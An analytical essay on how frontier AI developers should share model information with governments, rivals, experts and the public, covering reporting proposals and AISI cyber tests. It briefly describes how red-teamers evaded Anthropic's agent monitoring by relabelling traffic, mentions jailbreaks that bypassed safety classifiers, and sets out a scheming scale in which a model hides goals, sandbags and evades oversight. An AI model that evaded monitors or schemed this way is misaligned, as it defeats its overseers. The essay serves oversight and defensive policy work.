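# Who should be told what about an AI model, and when: sharing information by type of threat and stage of deployment

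## What developers know about their models, and who else needs it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Few companies can afford to train one, and the company that does, called its developer, has most of the available information about it, including what went into it, how it scored on tests for dangerous skills, what employees use it for, and how outsiders have tried to abuse it. Other people need some of this information. A government cannot prepare for a model that finds flaws in banking software if it has never heard of the model, and a rival company may not know that its own model shares a weakness the developer has found. But some test results would help attackers more than anyone else, so publishing everything is not a solution. Much of the debate over AI transparency is therefore about which facts should go to which recipients,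 and at what point in the model's life.

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, warn that regulators who know much less than the firms may regulate too heavily just as easily as too lightly. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, give an example of officials caught off guard: early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not deal with foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, base their advice to policymakers partly on the assumptions that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices but that their incentives do not match the public interest.

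### What each stage teaches the developer

A developer trains a model by adjusting its internal parameters, first on a large body of text and other data and later on practice tasks that reward some outcomes over others. Staff know the data, computing power and reward scheme, and they can test intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders should see some of this too. Tests during training could expose troubling behaviour that barely shows in the finished model, and a sample of the practice tasks could reveal tasks that encourage such behaviour.

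Developers often use a new model internally to write code, generate training data and help with research before they offer it to anyone else. They learn from this how long the model works without a person steering it, how much of its output an expert checks, and where their own controls fail. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent a staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems the company uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer). Charnock and colleagues report that one flaw was that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitoring. Most outside testing consists of questioning the finished model through an external interface, which could not have revealed this flaw.

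Testing before release overlaps with internal use and takes two main forms. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, here mainly whether it can do something dangerous. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model do harm or get past its safeguards. The results can be hard to interpret. A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it does not know the answer or because a hidden instruction forbids it to reply, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that outside testers need non-public information to tell the two apart. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch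 dangerous requests. The testers found several ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many requests), and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

In a restricted release, the developer gives only selected users access to the model or some of its functions. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, to roughly 50 partners for defensive work, and said the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) report these figures in *The time window before biological AI spreads*. They call such a period the embargo window, when the developer already has grounds for worry and defenders still have time to act.

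When developers release a model to the general public, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card does not always come out on the same day as the model. According to Pistillo and Stix, OpenAI made GPT-4o available in May 2024 and published its system card on 8 August, but released o1-preview and its card together that September. After release, developers learn from monitoring what people try to do with the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven OpenAI reports on malicious use between February 2024 and June 2025, some of them about influence operations and state-affiliated groups.

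Knowledge about a model thus improves as the chance to act on it shrinks. Trump and colleagues connect this with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980, in which people can steer a technology early on but know too little about it, and have less control once they have the evidence. A developer that warns people early will sometimes be wrong, but one that waits for certainty will tend to warn them when they can do the least.

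### Who could act on the information

Other developers can use this information immediately. A company that learns of a new jailbreak can test it on its own model and fix any weakness it finds. Kolt and colleagues also expect firms to revise their emergency plans and customer checks in response to one another's reports.

Different parts of government need information for different decisions. Security agencies and AI security institutes, such as the UK's AISI and the United States' CAISI, can decide which further tests a worrying model needs. Most of the institutes have no regulatory powers, so a regulator must decide whether a firm's precautions meet the law. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives governments the weightier decision of when to restrain AI development, and calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles so that officials do not act too late. The paper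 concedes that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities. This weakens the plan somewhat, because officials could receive every score on time and still not recognize when restraint is needed.

Without a law, the developer decides how much of what it knows about a model reaches a government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on information sharing. In its framework, that developer says only that it would "aim to" tell the authorities about a model whose capabilities posed a serious unmitigated risk, and that it "may" include test results.

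Independent researchers can judge whether a safety claim is sound if they see the evidence behind it. Warnings are of most concrete use to the people who must defend against a threat. A browser maker can write a patch, and a company that makes synthetic DNA can update the software that checks its orders. The public's decisions are less specific, such as whether to hand their work to a model or press for legislation. Public knowledge also puts pressure on the developer. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that if nothing about an outside review is published, the company faces no public pressure to deal with what the reviewers found.

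### Why a developer might keep quiet

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Its typology includes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and attention hazards, where drawing notice to something already known raises the risk. A model's score on a biological test contains no instructions, but it could help an ill-intentioned reader choose which model to try to misuse.

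Information that could be misused does not automatically have to be kept secret. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) examined three cases from biology, including the experiments that altered the H5N1 influenza virus, and proposed that scientists disclose information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. By that test, the form and audience of a disclosure matter as much as its content. Lewis and colleagues also wanted scientists to consider the hazard before doing the work, because a finding is much harder to contain once several people have it.

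The remaining reasons, which Kolt and colleagues name, are trade secrets, reputation, legal liability and the fear that competitors will not take part. A description of a new model may help a rival build one, and an accident report may frighten customers. Either document might also end up in court, because papers that a company shares with an assessor can become subject to compelled disclosure. A firm that reports alone takes on all these risks, which its silent competitors avoid.

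A transparency measure meant to reveal a race between developers could also speed it up. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on internal deployments that if a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, other companies might feel compelled to do the same.

Requiring firms to publish whatever their safety tests show also gives them a reason to test less rigorously, a risk that Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) feared that firms would suppress information if they lacked legal protection, and suggested safe harbours, which shield a company from liability for what it reports. Safe harbours may help with lawsuits, but they don't protect a firm's reputation.

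When a developer withholds information, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is hazardous or just embarrassing. Two proposals aim to let them know that something has been withheld. Charnock and colleagues, writing on embedded assessments, would let a developer remove sensitive material from an evaluator's report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and would have the evaluator state whether the cuts affect the conclusions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out four levels of disclosure. At the most restrictive level, researchers immediately register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or protections exist. Readers would then know that someone had made a judgement about the hazard, though they would still have to trust it.

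### Sharing, reporting and response

People who agree that a company should share a fact with outsiders may still have different channels in mind. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three channels that often go by the same name and compares them on four points. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

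| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, with no particular event to set it off | After an incident, within a fixed period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all the participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning from one another and preventing harm | Awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
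| Actors | Companies, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |

If testers find a new jailbreak that nobody has used yet, passing it to other developers is information sharing. This is normally voluntary, and the Forum's members have had an agreement for it since March 2025. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to bring down a hospital's network, the law may require the developer to notify an authority within days, which is incident reporting. Incident response includes closing the criminal's account, tracing what the model did and helping the hospital recover.

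The Forum worries about mixing voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting. If taking part in a sharing scheme could trigger a legal duty to report, firms would share less. If the law defined incidents too broadly, trivial reports would bury serious ones. The Forum therefore prefers voluntary channels for near misses and early signals. This is sensible up to a point, but the Forum's members are among the companies bound by reporting laws, and their approach puts the earliest warnings in the one channel that usually carries no obligation. Under the scheme proposed by Kolt and colleagues, developers would report near misses to governments and independent experts as well as to other developers. The disagreement is partly about whether firms disclose more or less when reporting is voluntary. The Forum reported "promising" results from its first year, but that assessment comes from the participants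 themselves.

### A browser flaw and a DNA order

Who should be told depends on the threat. If a model discovers an unknown flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker should be told first because it can write a patch, and most of the danger is gone once users have installed it. Cybersecurity already has practices for such cases. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists, which puts pressure on the vendor to act quickly.

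A model might find a way past the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, doubts that a countdown to publication suits this case, because a fix may take far longer than software custom allows, or may never come. Publication would then show attackers a way past the screening that still works. Disclosure still "need not be binary", he writes, and the makers of the screening tools, policymakers and biosecurity professionals may all need to know. A fix is sometimes possible. Trump and colleagues cite work from 2025 on AI protein-design tools that strained screening software, and conclude that defenders can strengthen the software if they get an early warning and something to test against.

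Who should be told first about a biological finding also depends on the finding. Millett observed in 2024 that a few commercial suppliers do most gene synthesis, so a developer can report a gap in screening first to a fairly short list of recipients. There is no such list for a finding that a model helps beginners through difficult laboratory work, because the relevant expertise is scattered across universities, hospitals, public-health laboratories and surveillance networks. Trump and colleagues expect assessment alone to take weeks or months. For findings of this kind, researchers may publish the overall result and withhold the method. To warn the biosecurity community early, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave aggregate results without operational detail.

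The stage of deployment matters just as much. Before anyone outside has the model, privately telling the browser's maker about a flaw gives it a head start over attackers. After general release, anyone with the same model may find the same flaw, so keeping it secret protects users less, and they need a public warning telling them to install the patch. Even a head start may not be enough. Trump and colleagues remark that, at the scale of Mythos Preview, a model can find flaws faster than institutions can check and repair them. In the biological case, the developer may be best placed to use its own test result, provided it still has time to add safeguards or hold the model back.

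### Four questions for any disclosure

Pistillo and Stix organise their proposal around what developers should share, when, with whom, and how recipients should keep it secure. Judging a disclosure that has already happened requires slightly different questions: what the developer shared and what it held back, who received the information, when they received it (in stages of the model's life as well as in days), and what they could do with it.

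The last question is easy to forget because delivering a report can seem like the end of the job. The Frontier Model Forum points out that having a mechanism to receive incident reports is not the same as having the capacity to act on them. The same is true of voluntary briefings. An AI security institute may understand a warning but have no power to delay the release, while a regulator with that power may have no staff who can interpret the test.

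## A proposal that sorts information by category and recipient

By 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, had collected more than 2,000 reports of AI harms in its public AI Incident Database. The database covers only tangible harms from systems already in use, so it omits near misses and warnings about models still in training. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt and colleagues, proposes that developers share this missing information with governments, one another and outside specialists, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, and much of the proposal concerns what would make a company willing to take part.

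### Three categories and their recipients

The first category, "development and deployment", covers how a company builds a model and what people use it for. It includes the model's architecture, computing power, training data and reward functions, plans for upcoming training runs, and usage statistics. Only governments receive this information.

"Risks and harms" covers safety test results, incidents, near misses, and evidence of dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. "Mitigations" covers the model's safeguards and the company's own precautions, such as staff screening and audits, including cases where these failed or the company did not use them. Information in both categories goes to governments, participating developers and independent experts.

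The proposal divides information by how commercially sensitive it is. A rival could use a description of a training method to build a better product, but it needs only the test result to check its own model for the same danger. Kolt and colleagues want governments to have both the description and the result. They compare governments to aviation regulators, who may inspect new aircraft technologies closely, and financial regulators, who get privileged access to new products.

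Two appendices apply the scheme to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the table lists some of their items. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Category and recipients | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment: governments only | Software used in training runs and its known flaws; locations of data centres; whether the model is meant for offensive or defensive cyber work | All biology-related training data; methods for improving particular biological skills; general tests of biological science; intended users |
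| Risks and harms: governments, participating developers, independent experts | Evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws, write malware or copy itself; incidents in which it found new flaws; theft or leaks of weights | Evidence that the model can help someone obtain or make a dangerous agent; improvement over methods that do not use AI; violations of usage policies |
| Mitigations: governments, participating developers, independent experts | Encryption, access controls, patching and staff screening; how users connect to the model | Decisions about dual-use papers in the training data; training the model to refuse; identity checks on users; plans for responding to deliberate misuse |

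The information officials would receive about training depends on the threat. For cybersecurity, they would learn which software and hardware the company relied on, because an attacker could break in through them. For biosecurity, they would learn which papers and laboratory protocols the model was trained on, because it could reproduce their contents. As evidence of danger, a biological result should show how much the model adds to what people can already do without AI, while the cyber appendix calls only for evidence of the model's skill.

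The cyber and biological lists differ most in their mitigations. Nearly all the cyber items protect the company's own systems from intruders, whereas the biological items limit what the model will tell people and who can use it. Developments since 2024 have made the cyber list look incomplete. To guard against hacking, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, a precaution that Kolt and colleagues had listed only under biology.

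The recipients, however, are the same in both appendices. Kolt and colleagues adjust them to the threat only within government, where they suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field. A developer could also tell only some government bodies about a dangerous capability. Outside government, the same competitors and the same broad class of experts would hear about both hacking and biological capabilities. This fits poorly with how differently the two kinds of finding need to be handled.

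### What a recipient needs

Kolt and colleagues look for four qualities in a government recipient:

- Information security: it can protect highly sensitive material from theft and misuse.
- Technical competence: it can understand the reports and draw conclusions from them.
- Governance capacity: it has the resources and legal authority to respond.
- Independence: it has reason to respond systematically and impartially.

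They call the combination of these four qualities a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop, and name several candidates, including the American and British AI safety institutes (now CAISI and the AI Security Institute), the US Federal Trade Commission and the White House science office. Most AI security institutes have no regulatory powers, so developers might have to report to several agencies to cover all four qualities. The agency that understands a report would then have to persuade the one with the power to act.

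Independent experts must also keep information secure. They need deep knowledge of a relevant field, preferably one where the government has little expertise, and a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be abused. They would read the reports and advise officials on what developers should report.

### Getting developers to take part

A company has several reasons to stay out of such a scheme, and Kolt and colleagues offer a remedy for each of the main ones. To protect trade secrets, they propose differential disclosure, which means giving different recipients different parts or versions of the same information. An incident report sent to competitors would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

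Reports to other developers and experts could leave out a company's name to protect its reputation. Governments that meet the four conditions would still receive the name. The authors concede that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it ran, and because so few companies can train frontier models, guessing correctly will often be easy.

Competition is harder to deal with, because a company that reports its failures lets rivals learn from them without reporting their own. Under the principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute information receive any, which gives firms a reason to join. The Frontier Model Forum's members now voluntarily share some information among themselves. The drawback of reciprocity is that if a contributor finds a jailbreak that works on most models, firms outside the scheme, which may well be the less careful ones, don't hear about it, and their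 users stay exposed. Kolt and colleagues also set no minimum contribution, so a firm might share very little and still learn a great deal.

Reciprocity does little for the first company to join, because no other company is sharing information yet. The proposed solution is a collective commitment backed by something like a bond. Each developer would pay a sum before joining and get it back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith. A firm that stopped reporting would lose the remainder. The deposit would have to be large to matter to companies of this size, and someone would have to judge what counts as good faith, but the proposal doesn't specify how large the deposit should be or who would judge.

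The last remedy, safe harbours, requires legislation, which could follow provisions in environmental and financial regulation. Safe harbours are meant to give lawyers less reason to advise against reporting, or against running a test whose result might look bad in court.

The scope of the protection is contentious. A narrow safe harbour would stop a claimant from using the report against the company but leave the company liable for any harm its model caused. A broad one would also protect the company from liability for that harm, so it could escape responsibility for a dangerous product by reporting it promptly. Kolt and colleagues refer to liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which suggests the narrow version. They also propose that regulators punish negligent or deliberate misreporting and that independent auditors help detect it.

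Researchers also use "safe harbour" to mean a protection for outsiders. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal to protect people who test models in good faith from legal action and from losing their accounts. Outsiders who find a problem would then be freer to report it, even if the company had not wanted them to look.

### One flaw, several reports

Suppose a developer is testing a model a few weeks before release. The model finds an unknown flaw in file-transfer software that many hospitals use, and writes a program to exploit it. Under the cyber appendix, this is evidence of a dangerous capability, so governments, participating developers and independent experts would all hear about it.

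The government would receive the fullest report. It would name the company and include the test results and details that only officials see, such as the data in the training set, the location of the data centres, and whether the company intends the model for security work. Officials could consult specialists elsewhere in government, ask the company about its design decisions, or request further tests.

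The report sent to other developers would leave out the company's training methods and might also leave out its name. Developers would learn how the testers found the skill and what safeguards the company had in place. They could then run similar tests on their own models and tighten their own safeguards. Independent experts would get much the same report and could advise officials on whether the skill was likely to extend to other hospital software.

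Kolt and colleagues don't specify whether the competitors' version should identify the flawed software. Their appendix lists descriptions of incidents in which a system "discovered novel vulnerabilities" among the items for all three groups. Read literally, this could mean telling several companies and an unknown number of experts about a flaw that nobody has fixed. Competitors can test their own models without knowing which program is affected, so it would be sensible to withhold its name until a patch exists.

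The software's maker, which has to write that patch, is not among the recipients. *Responsible Reporting* is about managing the risks of AI models, and it may assume that the developer would contact the maker anyway. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) focuses on the people who have to respond. It adapts the cybersecurity custom of telling those who can fix a flaw about it before making it public. A coordinator inside the US government would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and pass the important ones to "defenders", mainly agencies responsible for a particular risk, to give them as much time as possible to prepare before the news became public. In one of its two worked examples, testers find an offensive cyber skill in an unreleased model, and the government and developers use that skill to protect critical infrastructure.

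A coordinator also needs somewhere to send each report. When the plan came out, nobody in government was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that act autonomously or deceive their developers. The plan therefore asks the President or Congress to choose agencies to lead working groups of defenders, which would receive the reports and act on them.

### Overlaps and hazards

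Some information belongs in two categories. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an advanced alignment technique, a method of training a model to behave as its developer intends. The technique is a mitigation that competitors should see because it reduces risk, but it also helps make the model good, so it is a commercial secret. They decline to define the boundary precisely and offer their appendices as a guide.

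The appendices also leave some hard cases. Everyone in the scheme receives results showing that a model can help make a dangerous agent, but only governments receive results from general tests of experimental design. A test of whether a model can fix a failed laboratory procedure could fall into either category. Only governments may see the full list of biological training data, but competitors may learn which dual-use papers the company left out, and they could infer a good deal from that about what it kept.

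The developer would probably sort the information, and it has a commercial reason to label a doubtful item "development" and so keep it from competitors and experts. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of possible practices prepared for that year's AI Safety Summit, contains a partial remedy. Companies would write down their policies on what to share, and an independent panel from several disciplines could oversee the decisions.

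An item can be sorted correctly and still be unsafe to send. The cyber mitigations that go to competitors include access controls, staff screening and procedures for issuing login credentials. Detailed enough descriptions of these would help someone plan a break-in. The biological results could include which agents a model ranks as most hazardous and accessible, which might be useful to an attacker even without instructions for making them.

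Kolt and colleagues recognise that thieves might intercept reports and that recipients might misuse them, and they call for secure transmission. But they require governments and experts to show that they can protect sensitive information, while the stated condition for a developer is that it contributes. They suggest that all frontier developers could take part, wherever they are based, so a company with weak security or one under pressure from a hostile government could qualify. It would be safer to hold developers to the same security standard as other recipients.

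The level of detail could also vary within a category. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* applies this to safeguards. At the lowest level, an outside tester would see only a list of the safety mechanisms in use. At the next level, the company would add measures of how well its filters classify requests, and at the highest it would reveal the thresholds at which the filters act and even the classifiers' weights. Testers could examine the most sensitive material under supervision, for a limited time, while the company logged what they looked at. Competitors need less detail than testers, so the lowest level would often be enough for them.

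### When to report, and what the public learns

*Responsible Reporting* raises two questions about timing but leaves them open. One is whether a report should be due a set number of days before or after deployment, or when a model reaches some level of capability or risk. The other is whether governments should receive reports on a different schedule from everyone else. Pistillo and Stix take up the option of reporting when a model reaches a given capability.

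An earlier British proposal, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), was more definite. It suggested a voluntary pilot in which leading developers would give the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence only two kinds of information, capability evaluations and the computing power used in training. Developers would submit a "training run report" before training began and update it during training and before and after deployment. Ideally, the office would receive the first version at least a month before training and an updated one at least a month before deployment. A policy manager and two specialists could run the pilot.

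Three developers had just promised the UK government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone did not think access could replace written reports. Officials might lack the skill to repeat some of the company's tests, and using a model does not reveal everything about how it was made. A report could also reach them before the model was finished. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that information might leak to competitors and that firms might test less to avoid bad news, two of the concerns Kolt and colleagues later took up. They also raised the possibility of liability protection.

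Their plan was simpler because it had one recipient. Kolt and colleagues added competitors and outside experts, which makes a single timetable harder to set. Officials may want a rough early result so they can plan, while a competitor needs one firm enough to justify changing its own safeguards. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that before a frontier training run, companies could disclose its expected dates, its computing power, a description of the data and the capabilities they expect. It leaves open which of these should go to the public and which only to trusted governments.

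Kolt and colleagues' table of recipients does not include the public. They note that developers already publish some of the information in system cards and technical reports, and independent experts might partly stand in for the public. But people who use a model, or live near a laboratory where someone might misuse it, would depend on the discretion of experts they did not choose. The UK government's 2023 paper included the public, who would get general summaries of risk assessments, incidents and test results. Public authorities would get complete information, other developers a more limited version, and independent testers what they needed for their work. Officials could also pass commercially sensitive findings on to industry in combined or anonymous form, so that competitors could learn from them without seeing the original report.

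### What later practice took up

Differential disclosure has spread furthest. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, marks each item for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities or for "downstream providers", the companies that build products on a model. For some items, only the precision differs by recipient. If a model had 73 billion parameters, the AI Office would get the figure to at least two significant digits, and the others would get a range of 50 to 100 billion. If training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the AI Office could see that number, national authorities would see only the order of magnitude, and downstream providers would see nothing.

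Kolt and colleagues vary which items a recipient sees, but hardly consider varying how exact each item is. The European method could ease some of their boundary problems, because a rounded figure may be enough for a recipient's purpose and of little use to a rival. But under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, companies give the AI Office this documentation when it asks, so officials have to know there is something worth asking about.

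In the United States, California's SB 53 (2025), a transparency law for frontier developers, adopted other parts of the proposal. From January 2027, the state's emergency services office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on serious incidents. The law exempts companies' incident reports from public-records requests. This protects the companies from publicity more than from lawsuits, so it provides only part of the protection of a safe harbour. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish, but they have to describe and justify what they cut, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

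The public gets more information under this law than under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, since large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a model. The law gives competitors no special channel for receiving information. Its opening findings mention *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which lists *Responsible Reporting* among its references, though this doesn't show that the paper influenced the report or the law.

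Voluntary practice is less consistent. Under the company framework that received half marks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the developer may share model information, evaluation results and mitigation plans with governments. These are close to Kolt and colleagues' three categories. The developer promises only to consider sharing with organisations outside government. Neither the Californian law nor the European form includes the bond.

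Participants in the 2026 workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* were still calling for tiers of disclosure based on a recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. Some thought outsiders would often find a risk model's structure, meaning the chain of events by which harm might occur, more useful than its numerical estimates. The estimates may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere, so a developer could share the chain widely and give the estimates only to a few trusted technical bodies.

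## A proposal to give warning before a dangerous capability arrives

Pistillo and Stix want developers to report when a model reaches a given level of ability, which is one of the options Kolt and colleagues left open. The reports would start long before the ability is dangerous. Both work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Their proposal builds on the seventh of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to tell the public about their safety work and to give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, the details that were too sensitive to publish. The commitment doesn't specify which details these are or when the companies should share them.

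### Gaps in the rules of 2024

Pistillo and Stix reviewed the American and European legal requirements of the time, four voluntary codes, and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They complain that these texts rarely define what a developer must share. The voluntary commitments that the White House secured in 2023 call for reports on dangerous capabilities without specifying which ones, and Canada's code calls for "sufficient information" without explaining how much that is.

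The timing of reports was just as vague. The G7's code of conduct calls for reports on dangerous capabilities, but a developer could take that to mean either when it discovers the capability or when it releases the model. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection, but gave no deadline. OpenAI did not promise to tell any government anything before release.

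Pistillo and Stix thought the deadlines that did exist came too late for anyone to reduce the risk. System cards appear at release or afterwards. The EU's AI Act gives a developer up to two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has "high impact capabilities". Their criticism of the Act is a little too harsh, because the two weeks can also start when the developer learns that a model will have these capabilities, which may be well before it does.

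### Precursors, zones and red lines

In this proposal, a red line is a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A precursory capability is a simpler skill that a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. Pistillo and Stix took the idea from event trees, the diagrams that nuclear engineers use to trace how one failure could lead to another. They illustrate it with a thief, who needs steady hands to use tools, tools to pick a lock, and lock-picking skills to rob a vault.

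The proposal places the precursors on a scale that ends at the red line and divides the scale into zones. Its worked example is scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. In the zones furthest from the red line, a model can pursue goals, reason about itself and understand that other people can affect it. Further along, it can recognise that these people oversee it, that its goals differ from theirs, and that they are more likely to stop it if they find out. It can then hide its goals or deliberately do badly on a test to seem less capable, a tactic researchers call sandbagging. In the last zones, it can do all this undetected even under strong oversight.

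Companies had already drawn up partial lists. Anthropic named several simpler tasks that would precede a model's ability to operate on its own, including navigating computer systems, gathering resources and deceiving people. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had different lists for the same danger. Pistillo and Stix want the companies to agree on one list for each danger, showing the causal links between skills, so that reports from different companies would mean the same thing. They present their scheming list as an illustration and do not draw up lists for hacking or biological weapons, which would be a large part of the work needed to carry out the proposal.

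### Who would hear, and under what protection

Their first recommendation is that a developer should report a precursor as soon as a test detects it, before the model is on the market. They compare this with nuclear power, where a company states a planned plant's maximum output when it applies for a permit. The comparison is loose, because engineers choose a plant's output, whereas an AI developer often finds out what a model can do only by testing it.

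The reports would go to AI security institutes. These institutes have staff who understand the tests, they do not compete with the companies, and most cannot punish a company for what it reveals. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it also enforces the AI Act. Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between its safety staff and its enforcers, or leniency like that in European cartel law, under which the first company to hand over enough evidence pays no fine.

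They also want the institutes to protect information more strictly as it nears the red line. An early finding might need only ordinary confidentiality. A later one could be classified, and the institute would then discuss it only with company staff who held security clearances. Within a classification level, a government can further restrict access to people who work on a particular subject. Classification also exempts a report from freedom-of-information requests. When they wrote, Pistillo and Stix believed Britain's institute handled companies' information under a marking from the lowest of the country's three classification tiers.

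This grading protects a secret best when it is most dangerous, which is also when the most people need to prepare. A hospital's IT manager, for example, is unlikely to have a clearance. The fourth recommendation, on passing warnings between countries, includes a tool that could help here too. Intelligence agencies write some reports with a "tearline", a portion that gives the substance but omits the sources and methods, so that they can share it with people who are not allowed to see the rest. A British official could tell a Japanese counterpart that some model had learned to move between machines on a company network, without naming the developer or describing the test. Pistillo and Stix consider tearlines only for exchange between institutes, but an institute could also write one for hospitals.

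This kind of exchange had a precedent. In 2024 the British institute shared its test results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart, and the EU, the UK and the US already had agreements to protect each other's classified documents.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Tests by the UK's AISI show roughly how much notice such a scheme might give for hacking. The institute built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, which requires surveying the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering unfamiliar software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, which could serve as zones, with the completed attack as the red line.

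According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview then averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. The order of posts on AISI's blog gives a range of dates for each result.

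| Published in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| 19 February to 23 March | First tests on the range, covering seven models |
| 7 to 20 April | Mythos Preview finishes in 3 of 10 attempts; Opus 4.6 averages 16 steps |
| 28 April to 5 May | GPT-5.5 becomes the second model to finish |
| 5 to 21 May | A newer version of Mythos Preview finishes in 6 of 10 attempts |
| 7 to 21 July | GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, gets as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |

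Outsiders had at least 15 and at most 60 days of warning between the first set of results and the first completed attack, if they could see from the first post how far models had already come. The April post gives the 16-step average alongside Mythos Preview's completed attacks, so readers who first saw the figure there had no warning. Even 60 days overstates the warning, because Anthropic must have had the model for some time before announcing it on 7 April.

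Under Pistillo and Stix's scheme, Anthropic would have reported each milestone when an unfinished version of the model first reached it. The British and American institutes might have learned of each one some weeks earlier, depending on how often the company tested. They would then have had to decide whether to tell anyone who runs a network.

The danger was also closer than the averages suggested. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts. Those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in total, so the seven failed attempts averaged only about 18 steps, barely further than Opus 4.6 usually got. An official watching the average would have seen moderate progress, although the model could already finish the attack. For a warning system, the best attempt matters more than the typical one, since an attacker can try repeatedly.

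However, finishing this attack is a modest red line, because the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### Do the precursors really come first?

The proposal depends on the precursors being necessary for the dangerous capability. They are necessary in the simulated network because AISI designed the attack as a chain of steps, but a real attacker who buys a stolen password can skip the steps for stealing one. AI may also acquire capabilities in a different order from people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A list of precursors based on how human hackers learn could therefore place warnings at the wrong points.

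The scheming list is more convincing on this point, since it is hard to see how a model could plan to deceive its overseers without any idea that they exist. But a model might also learn to give misleading answers because training rewarded them, without the reasoning that the early zones describe. This could cause similar harm, and the expected warnings would be missing.

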